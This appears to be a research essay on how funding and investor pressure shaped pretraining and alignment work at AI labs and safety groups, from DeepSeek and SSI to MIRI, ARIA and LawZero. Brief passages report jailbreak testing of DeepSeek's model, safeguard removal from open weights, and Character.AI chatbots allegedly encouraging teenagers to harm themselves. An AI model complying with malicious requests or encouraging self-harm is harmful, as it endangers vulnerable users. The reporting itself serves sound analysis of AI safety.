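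Baichuan turned to medicine in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) describes this as an attempt to survive in a market that DeepSeek had transformed. Baichuan had pretrained its first medical model from scratch. The technical page *Baichuan-M2* states that the company built its second on a free model from Alibaba. Lee's argument about open-source models would predict this choice, which let Baichuan keep working on medical AI without paying for a new base model.

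Weak sales and a shortage of money are hard to separate as reasons for stopping, because a lab that can't attract customers will also struggle to attract investors. One test is whether a patient donor would have funded the work. Such a donor might well have let Adept continue, since its founders still believed in the research, but would have had little reason to pay 01.AI or Baichuan to reproduce a model that anyone could download.

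### Better offers for the researchers

Large companies could also offer researchers more compute and better pay than start-ups. Luan told Heath that there were probably fewer than 150 people in the world he would trust to train a frontier model with a very large budget. When so few people have the skill, a large company may pay hundreds of millions of dollars to hire an existing team, even if it has no use for the start-up's product. Microsoft told the CMA that it didn't want a second chatbot. It still agreed to pay $620 million to license Inflection's models and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*.

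This explanation fits Character.AI best. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company in 2021 after leaving Google. It lets people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. About 30 of its 130 employees also moved to Google, and investors received $88 a share, about 2.5 times the price in the last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Investors in Adept only got their money back. Character.AI also had a growing audience, so we can explain why its owners accepted without assuming that the product was failing or that the company had run out of money.

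Character.AI gave a technical reason for changing its research. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), it said that many more pretrained models had become available, so it would use them more "alongside our own" and put more resources into post-training, which adapts a pretrained model to a particular use. But its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that the company had largely abandoned the race to build language models against better-funded competitors, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal*.

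Both reasons may be true, but the company changed course just as it lost its founders and much of its research team. Those departures would have made pretraining harder even with plenty of money.

Better job offers explain much less about what happened at the other four companies. 36Kr reported that 01.AI dismissed its researchers before Alibaba made them offers, and neither Aleph Alpha nor Baichuan attributed its change of direction to losing staff. At Adept, two founders left months before the $350 million round, so people were leaving for reasons other than a shortage of cash. But the company's statement and Luan's later account both point to the cost of the next models as a main reason for the Amazon deal.

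### What happened to safety work

When the companies explained why they stopped training their own large models, none mentioned also ending a safety or alignment project. Most of what they gave up was capability research, though Inflection also gave up much of its work on a consumer product. None of the six had made alignment research its main purpose.

Aleph Alpha is a partial exception, because it had promoted its Luminous models as more transparent than American and Chinese ones. Transparency helps outsiders check a model, though it isn't an alignment method. Stanford researchers ranked Luminous near the top of their transparency index until at least May 2024, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Aleph Alpha later stopped supporting Luminous but continued this work on a smaller scale, promising customers that PhariaAI would be auditable and releasing one of its two small models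 in a version with extra alignment training.

Character.AI has had serious safety problems, but they don't clearly result from its decision to stop pretraining. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company and Google were settling lawsuits from families in several states. The cases involved teenagers who had died by suicide or whom chatbots had allegedly encouraged to harm themselves. Post-training shapes much of how a chatbot responds to a distressed user, and Character.AI had said it would give that stage more resources. Whether it put more resources into safety is not public.

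When a company gives up large-scale pretraining, it may also indirectly set back alignment research by leaving one fewer place to test some methods on a large model. A company that builds on someone else's model can still change that model's behaviour through post-training, but it can't test an alignment method that has to begin in pretraining, such as removing dangerous material from the data.

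## DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Google DeepMind: labs under less pressure to raise money

If the need to raise money narrows a lab's research, labs that don't need to raise it should choose different research. Three labs have come close to not needing to. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek until 2026, investors gave Safe Superintelligence billions of dollars without asking for a product, and Google has covered DeepMind's costs since buying it in 2014.

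### DeepSeek's hedge fund money

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded that trades using computer models. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which most start-ups would have needed a large funding round to buy.

Liang looked for outside money at first. He told 36Kr in May 2023 that venture capitalists were wary because they would eventually have to sell their shares and wanted a product soon. He meant to put research first, so he expected to have trouble getting their money. High-Flyer had a research budget, and he said it could also redirect some of the several hundred million yuan it gave to charity each year. DeepSeek did without investors partly because Liang expected them to refuse. In July 2024, he told 36Kr that money had never been the problem, but American bans on exporting advanced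 chips were.

### Getting more from each chip

Much of DeepSeek's best-known research made models cheaper to train and run. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). In most layers, the model selects 8 of 256 small "expert" networks to process the token, along with one that processes every token.

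DeepSeek also cut the memory a model needs while it generates text. A model stores information about every earlier token to avoid recomputing it. Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads, the parts that use information from earlier text. In an ordinary design, each head would store two lists of 128 numbers for every token, so the heads in one layer would together store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed list of 512 numbers that all the heads share, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. That is 576 numbers, about one fifty-seventh as many, so a chip can serve more users at once.

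According to DeepSeek's technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. At Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs took 12.3 to 22.6 percent of research compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its research compute for V3 cost roughly $25 million to $45 million, excluding salaries.

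The shortage of chips explains DeepSeek's focus on efficiency better than patient funding does, though the funding may have helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. The United States then banned the export of those to China too. Any lab that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to get more out of the ones it has, regardless of who owns the lab.

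Patient funding better explains why DeepSeek was still pretraining large models at all. 01.AI started in the same year and faced the same export rules, but it had venture investors, and 36Kr reported that it dismissed its pretraining teams in the month DeepSeek released V3. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek had inherited a large cluster and its models were better. Liang could also give those models away and publish their methods. He argued that keeping a model secret gives only a temporary advantage, which would be hard to argue to investors who are paying for that advantage.

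### DeepSeek raises about $23 billion

DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026, in a round of more than $7 billion. Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he had repeatedly told investors the month before that he was still pursuing AGI. The investors knew his priorities when they invested, and they couldn't outvote him.

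In a second round in October, DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion, from nearly 30 investors. It doubled its target partway through because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and because it wanted protection in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble. These details come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

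That second reason is financing risk. A lab that fears investors will stop funding it has good reason to raise money now, even if it doesn't need it yet. DeepSeek had avoided the funding market for three years, but its plans now depended on chips whose price other buyers were pushing up.

State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied 27 percent of the money raised in October, or about $4.3 billion, up from 2 percent in June. Two Chinese chipmakers, SMIC and CXMT, also invested and could gain DeepSeek as a customer. Company registration records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) also list several venture capital firms, including IDG Capital and Gaorong Capital. Liang had expected investors of this kind to want quick products. They may have become more patient, or DeepSeek's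 fame may have made them confident that they could sell their shares at a profit without a quick product.

### Little published safety research from DeepSeek

DeepSeek published little on alignment before 2026, although no outside investor could have stopped it from studying the subject. Its paper on the R1 reasoning model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests, some of which DeepSeek added in response to reviewers. DeepSeek rated R1 without extra filters as about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

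Outside tests were less favourable. In the same month the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. The American government sees DeepSeek as a rival, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test.

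DeepSeek has helped safety research indirectly, because academics can examine its free models in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow with theirs. The same openness lets other people remove the safeguards. In his interviews with 36Kr, Liang talked about curiosity, original research and AGI far more than about the danger of losing control of AGI. Since a patient funder left him free to choose what the lab worked on, his priorities are the simplest explanation for how little alignment work it published.

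### Safe Superintelligence and its single product

Sutskever instead founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI promised on its website to build "one product: a safe superintelligence" and said its business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever's former team had trouble getting compute at OpenAI, and SSI looks like an attempt to keep research from having to compete with products at all.

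Investors accepted these terms. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists a first round of $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024 and a second of $2 billion at $32 billion in April 2025. SSI therefore sold at most 20 percent of the company in the first round and about 6 percent in the second, which raised twice as much. The start-ups that gave up pretraining, by contrast, had to sell more of the company each time. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) reported that Google's parent company and Nvidia had both invested, so even a lab under less pressure to raise money had backers that sell chips or computing.

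In November 2025 Patel asked Sutskever how SSI could test its ideas on $3 billion when OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that his rivals spent much of their money on serving customers and on the salespeople, engineers and feature research that a product needs, then split the rest among many projects. He also said that a lab doing something different doesn't need the largest scale to prove an idea. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of experiments that used no more than 64 chips each.

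The argument is partly right. If OpenAI divided $5 billion a year of research compute equally among ten projects, each would get $500 million a year, which SSI could match for a few years. But Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard design only after people tested it at larger and larger scales. A lab with 50 ideas and little compute might not recognise the best one. Sutskever himself told Musk in 2017 that nearly all progress came from running big experiments quickly.

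### How long $3 billion lasts

Sutskever told Patel he expected AI that can learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. If SSI had to make $3 billion last that long, it could spend $600 million a year for 5 years but only $150 million a year for 20. He said SSI might give up its plan to go straight to superintelligence, partly because the wait could be long. He had no plan for revenue and said the answer would "reveal itself" after the research.

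SSI therefore still had a limited runway. It could work for a time without anyone judging it by sales, but how long depended on how hard the research turned out to be.

In July 2026, Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), according to a person briefed on the deal who spoke to Seetharaman of Reuters. This brought the total SSI had raised to about $8 billion. SSI said its research was now "worth scaling", so it would use the money to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

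Nvidia (2026) says it invested in SSI after getting "rare access" to SSI's research. SSI had avoided public demonstrations, but it still received its money in stages, and it privately showed results to Nvidia, which funded the largest stage. A private showing suits slow research better than a public one because an expert can judge an unfinished idea that wouldn't impress customers.

It is unclear how demanding Nvidia was. Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks. Nvidia also sells chips, so it benefits when SSI spends the money on Nvidia systems, even if the research fails. An investor that could profit only from its SSI shares might have wanted more proof.

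### What SSI has published

FutureSearch (2026) found that by mid-November, 29 months after it was founded, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration. In late August, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported a rumour of a launch (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026), but no launch followed. FutureSearch puts the chance of any release or announcement by the end of the year at 8 percent, and the chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028 at 42 percent.

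SSI fits the prediction better than any other lab described here. It has no product to sell and has spent more than two years on a direction that its founder says other companies aren't following. It is less clear whether that direction is safety research. Sutskever told Patel that alignment may be difficult because models generalise unreliably. A model learns human values from a limited set of examples and may apply them wrongly in new situations, just as it may fail at a new kind of programming task. If he is right, work on better generalisation would make models both safer and more capable. SSI also says on its website that it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but nobody outside the company can check whether safety is staying ahead.

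SSI's secrecy also prevents other labs from using any alignment methods it has developed, so anything it has learned so far protects only its own models. Commercial labs, by contrast, publish at least some of their safety work.

Sutskever has also become less sure that insulation is good for safety. He told Patel he now places more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. This gives SSI a reason other than revenue to release a model early. If it does, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it acted for safety or because it needed money.

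### Thinking Machines and its departing staff

Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, the largest first round in Silicon Valley's history. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta within months. In January 2026, co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz and founding team member Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026) in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*.

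The lab had plenty of runway with two billion dollars, but it couldn't match what larger companies offered individual researchers. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff told Kahn and Goldman that money was the main reason for the departures. Meta had reportedly offered some people hundreds of millions of dollars. Shares in a young lab are also hard to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing stock market listings.

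The same researcher said the lack of a clear product direction had frustrated some staff, though the lab had since resolved this. Kahn and Goldman note that Zoph went to work for OpenAI's head of applications, not its head of research, which may mean he wanted to build products. Some researchers seem to have wanted products sooner than their well-funded lab provided them, although the usual account is that investors push for products and researchers resist.

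The departures could also have made it harder for Thinking Machines to raise more money. It had been discussing a round at a $50 billion valuation, and the former researcher suggested that OpenAI had hired its people partly to disrupt those talks. SSI lost only Gross to Meta, after Sutskever refused to sell the company. Sutskever told Patel that Gross had gained "a lot of near-term liquidity" by leaving, meaning money he could use soon.

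Thinking Machines then secured compute and moved towards products. In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest more and supply at least one gigawatt of systems, with delivery planned for early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the lab released its first model, Inkling, in July and let people download it. Sacra, a site that researches private companies, says the lab launched another model in November but is keeping its weights private until outsiders have tested its safety. This is a modest sign that a lab selling products can still delay a release for safety. Thinking Machines took about a year to go from its first funding round to a widely available model, while SSI, with more money and more time, has not released one.

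### DeepMind's years of losses

DeepMind never had to raise another funding round after Google bought it. The London lab lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed. The loss was less than 2 percent of the $34 billion profit that Google's owner, Alphabet, made that year. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit depended on what Alphabet chose to pay it.

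DeepMind used this freedom for research that took years. It began trying to predict the shapes of proteins in 2016 and largely succeeded in 2020 with a system called AlphaFold, which later earned two DeepMind scientists a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind had no customer waiting for the system and gave away its predictions.

But DeepMind also liked public contests. It demonstrated AlphaFold's abilities in a competition that biologists hold every two years, and its AlphaGo program became famous in 2016 by beating a champion at the board game Go. If a lab with no funding rounds chose such projects, OpenAI's choice of Dota needs no financial explanation. DeepMind did have to keep its parent company interested, though, and a famous victory can help do that.

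DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, similar to a non-profit's, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google had paid for the research and wanted to keep control of it. A parent company that covers every loss has more power over a lab than a minority investor does, even if it rarely uses that power.

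### What changed after ChatGPT

Alphabet had more than $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2022, so its labs were in no danger of running out of money. Their research policy still changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company would publish work only after turning it into products. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to form Google DeepMind, whose first big project was Gemini, a family of models to compete with OpenAI's.

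The Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. Teams working on Gemini had priority, and others had to compete for data and compute. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to the company denied that it suppressed such papers and said it routinely published security research after warning the developers affected.

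These complaints closely resemble those of OpenAI's researchers in 2026, although the two labs had very different sources of money. This resemblance is the best evidence that competition can narrow research even when a lab doesn't need to raise funds. Comparing DeepMind before and after ChatGPT is stronger than comparing different labs, because DeepMind's owner and chief executive stayed the same.

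However, a parent company that spares a lab from funding rounds can still pass on pressure from its own investors. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its stock market value on one day in February 2023, after its new chatbot made a factual mistake in an advertisement. Google's managers had to reassure shareholders as well as catch up with a rival.

Safety research continued after the change. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39 percent the year before and by another 37 percent so far that year. In 2025 the lab published a long plan for AGI safety. It also scaled back work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for examining models, because the results were disappointing. The team's growth doesn't show its share of compute, which may have fallen if Gemini's grew faster.

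### How far the comparison goes

The three labs made some choices that would have been difficult for a young company close to its next funding round. DeepMind worked on proteins for years, DeepSeek published its methods and SSI released nothing. Although all three were under less pressure to raise money, they approached safety differently. Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the world's largest commercial companies, has published far more alignment research than DeepSeek or SSI.

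The founders are one likely reason. DeepMind's founders were discussing the dangers of advanced AI before Google bought it, and Sutskever had led a team working on those dangers. They also chose their funders. A founder who wants to do slow research will look for funders willing to wait, so the choice of research may influence the funding as much as the reverse. An ordinary start-up given $8 billion would not necessarily behave like SSI.

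DeepSeek also differs from the other two labs in its country and its access to chips, and either difference could explain its work on efficiency. DeepSeek and SSI made considerable progress on their early funding, but then needed much more compute, and shortages led both to seek more money in 2026. Google designs its own AI chips, which protects its lab from some of those shortages. Patient funding seems mostly to delay the search for large investors rather than remove the need for it, at least for a lab that wants to train frontier models.

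DeepSeek's future will show more than its past about how outside investors affect a lab's research. Liang still controls the lab and works under the same export rules, but he now has dozens of outside shareholders. If DeepSeek stops publishing its methods or moves researchers to products over the next few years, its new investors will be a more plausible cause than they would be at a lab that had always had outside investors, though stronger competition could have the same effect.

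## Alignment research groups that depend on donors, grants or small investments

Independent alignment groups spend far less than DeepSeek or SSI, often only a few million dollars a year, mostly on salaries. Few of them have anything to sell, so a handful of donors usually decide how long they can keep working. In November 2022 many of them lost one of those donors, the FTX Future Fund, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed within a week.

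### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It aimed to give away at least $100 million that year. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

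FTX and people connected to it had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which cites the New York Times. Anthropic received $500 million of that as an investment, leaving a little over $30 million for the other organisations.

The smaller groups were still in a worse position than Anthropic. FTX had bought shares in Anthropic, so the people managing the bankruptcy could sell those shares to other investors, which they did in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic kept the money FTX had invested. A charity gives nothing in return for a grant, and American bankruptcy law lets creditors try to recover recent payments for which a failed company got nothing of similar value.

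Awesome Capital's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023), a repost of a Reuters story, describes university researchers who never received promised funds and others who were trying to repay grants before they were ordered to. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, said it would return $1.25 million. In 2023, FTX's bankruptcy managers sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety.

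The risk of having to repay a grant shortens a group's runway even if creditors never claim the money. Suppose a group has $2 million, half of it from FTX, and spends $1 million a year. Its money would last two years, but only one if it sets the FTX half aside in case creditors ask for it.

Grantees could apply for replacement money through *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, a call from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor. Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 to help some of the affected people change careers, which suggests they had left their projects or expected to. There doesn't seem to be a public list of the alignment projects that closed or shrank, so the damage to research is hard to measure.

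### How much depends on a few donors

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Early that year it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research through a single call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

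The accounts of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has worked on AI risk for more than twenty years, show how much one donor can matter. MIRI (2025) expected to start 2026 with $10 million in reserve and a budget of about $8 million, giving it 15 months of runway. It aims to hold at least two years of reserves, or about $16 million, so it expected to fall about $6 million short.

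The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together enough for about five more months of operation. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose gift alone paid for 15 months. Moskovitz gave 61 percent of the combined total, and the small donors gave 11 percent.

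Smaller groups can have much less runway. Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, asked for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to expand and keep operating until June 2027. Without that money, its funds would last until mid-December 2026.

Alignment research has few donors, so a group that two or three of them turn down has few others to ask, though this doesn't mean that donors dictate the research. Two of these donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also invested in Anthropic's first funding round, so a crash in AI shares could reduce their donations just as labs were cutting their own budgets.

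### MIRI's failed research programme

In 2017 MIRI started several new lines of alignment research that involved much more engineering than its earlier mathematical work, and kept most of the details secret. MIRI (2017) calculated that if it grew as planned, it would have only about nine months of runway at the start of 2019, even after receiving the next $1.25 million instalment of a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy.

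MIRI gave up on its new research directions when it had plenty of money. Its executive director, Nate Soares, said they had "largely failed" because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to continue (MIRI, 2020). MIRI also reported that its funding was good and that it would not run a fundraiser that winter. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2020) gives slow progress as the reason for rethinking the strategy.

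MIRI was not short of money when it called its main research a failure, so it wasn't covering for a lack of funds. Donors didn't punish it for the decision either. The following spring, an anonymous donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, its largest gift until then, and limited how much of it MIRI could spend each year. MIRI's decision is therefore good evidence that a lab can drop its main research for scientific reasons. But outsiders can't check whether the research deserved to be dropped, because so little of it is public and MIRI has not said how large a model it used, if it used one at all.

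MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It attributes its long break from fundraising partly to large gifts and partly to scaling back its alignment research (MIRI, 2024). It has since turned to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence (MIRI, 2025), so most of the money donors now give it won't pay for testing alignment methods.

### Ought and Conjecture

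Ought, a Californian non-profit, studied whether people could oversee work too complicated for any one of them to judge if they split it into pieces. OpenAI later gave its Superalignment team a similar problem. In Ought's early experiments, each participant saw only a small part of a problem, worked on it for a few minutes and passed the answer on. If this worked, AI models could do each piece and people could check it.

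Experiments with people were slow. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Ought could give some of the pieces to a language model and began building Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts their results. Ought argued that real users would help it learn how to supervise a model's steps instead of just its final answers. In September 2023, Elicit became a separate company and raised $9 million from investors.

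Donors funded Elicit before investors did, and the FTX Future Fund granted Ought $5 million for it in 2022. Investor pressure therefore doesn't explain Ought's shift towards a product, which Ought justified on research grounds. Money may have affected the later decision to form a company, since Elicit could earn revenue and Ought had just seen a major donor fail.

The new company, Elicit, has to satisfy customers and investors, which could limit which parts of the original question it pursues. Customers will pay for an assistant whose steps are easy to check, but they have little reason to pay for a test of whether checking those steps would catch a model trying to deceive them. Elicit has used decomposition on models near the frontier because it could pay for access to some of the best commercial ones, but neither Elicit nor Ought could train such a model to reason by decomposition from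 the start.

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022 as an investor-funded company because they thought investors could provide far more money than donors. Its backers included Bankman-Fried, and critics later estimated that it had raised about $10 million. At first it worked on several subjects, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In February 2023 it announced a new main plan, "cognitive emulation", to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps and has predictable limits.

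Leahy and Alfour presented cognitive emulation as a safer way to build powerful AI while other labs were racing ahead. The announcement came three months after the FTX collapse, but there is no public evidence that any investor asked Conjecture to change direction. Cognitive emulation was closer to a sellable product than interpretability was, so the change may have suited investors anyway. Conjecture's published interpretability work used small models such as GPT-2, and the company doesn't appear to have published a test of cognitive emulation on a frontier-size model.

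### ARIA cancels its largest machine-learning award

Public funders don't need a product or a return. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to get mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. The programme's budget is £59 million (roughly $79 million), according to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

The original plan was a "gatekeeper" that would let operators act on an AI's proposal, such as a schedule for a power grid, only if the AI could prove that the chance of harm was below a set limit. Researchers would supply a mathematical model of the grid and a definition of harm, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people could use a powerful AI to find the proof without having to trust the AI.

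ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit to develop the machine learning. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* required the winner to propose technical milestones, agree them with ARIA, and report on progress and costs every quarter until the end of 2027.

ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed in November 2025. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to gain most of the needed abilities soon, which made a dedicated team much less valuable. When he told a colleague that he would probably select nobody, the colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately.

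ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. In an earlier version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also announced that it would drop a planned call for uses in physical systems and concentrate on cybersecurity. After succeeding Dalrymple as director, Ammann published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she adds that countries had become less likely to agree to require gatekeepers.

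The pace at the commercial labs changed, but nobody ran out of money and no investor was involved. The £18 million (about $24 million) was less than 5 percent of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, so ARIA would have been paying for a small team to compete with some of the richest companies in the world. Lee used similar reasoning when 01.AI stopped pretraining its largest models.

ARIA's choices also shifted towards early results. Dalrymple said the programme had to make an impact sooner and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. ARIA now offers cybersecurity teams funding for eight-week sprints and reviews applications every quarter. Like venture investors, a public agency can come to prefer quick results if it expects AI to change the world before a slow project finishes.

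The proof tools should work with whatever models are available, including the largest. But ARIA cancelled the award before the winning team could train its own model for the gatekeeper.

### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025. It started with £15 million (about $20 million) and computing from Amazon and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first 60 grants, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

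The UK AI Safety Institute's £27 million in grants to 60 alignment research teams averages £450,000 a project. The UK government's notice for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, gave typical awards as £50,000 to £1 million. DIGIT reported that the fund could also offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported over 800 applications, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The fund has not published a common test for renewing a grant, and no single model size applies to projects that range from economics to learning theory.

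The Alignment Project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, so some researchers who want to check the labs' work now depend on the labs to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute runs the fund, which should limit any one company's influence, and there is no sign that a backer has blocked a project. It would be more worrying if a lab supplied both the money and the only model a researcher could use to test an idea.

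### LawZero and Scientist AI

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. An ordinary language model is trained to continue human writing and may pick up people's dishonesty and goals along with their knowledge. Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes how the model is trained. Measurements and proven results enter the training data as facts, and everything else enters as a record that someone said it. A web page claiming that the earth is flat therefore teaches the model only that someone made the claim. The training also never rewards the model for the consequences of its answers, so it should have no incentive to distort those answers.

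The model could then act as a guardrail for another AI. Suppose it estimates a 30 percent chance of serious harm if the other AI answers a question about making a toxin, and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. Answering would raise the estimated risk by 28 percentage points, so if the designers allow an increase of only 1 point, the system withholds the answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that this training rewards both accuracy and honesty. The target is the probability that a perfectly rational reasoner would reach from the same data. A real model will only approximate that probability, and only a large experiment can show how closely a large model does so.

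LawZero does not appear to have published such an experiment. Its *Research* page describes a study of whether language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. The study used existing open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters and did not test Scientist AI.

LawZero started with 15 staff and about $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, until December 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among its first donors. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, put its total funding at more than $35 million by August 2025.

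By July 2026 LawZero had about 40 staff, wanted 100 within a year and was asking the Canadian government to help pay for compute (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Nvidia donated compute later that month. In September Canada and Germany promised C$300 million, roughly US$220 million (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero (2026) described the funding as "up to" that amount, so it may come in instalments or with conditions, but none are public.

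LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Two governments have now promised it about six times what it had raised by August 2025. They seem to want more than safety research, since LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build its computing infrastructure in Canada, and Canada's AI minister spoke of the country's "sovereign AI capacity". LawZero can meet these demands fairly easily without changing its research. Its independence may be harder to keep in 2027, when, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it plans to demonstrate its first working products.

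### What these budgets can buy

A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The table uses a round figure of $500 million per run and converts other currencies at approximate rates.

| Money | US dollars | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Average Alignment Project grant | $0.6 million | 0.1% |
| MIRI's planned spending in 2026 | $8 million | 1.6% |
| Elicit's first investment round | $9 million | 1.8% |
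| ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award | $24 million | 5% |
| Alignment Project's first 60 grants | $36 million | 7% |
| Whole Safeguarded AI programme | $79 million | 16% |
| Canada and Germany's promise to LawZero | up to $220 million | up to 44% |

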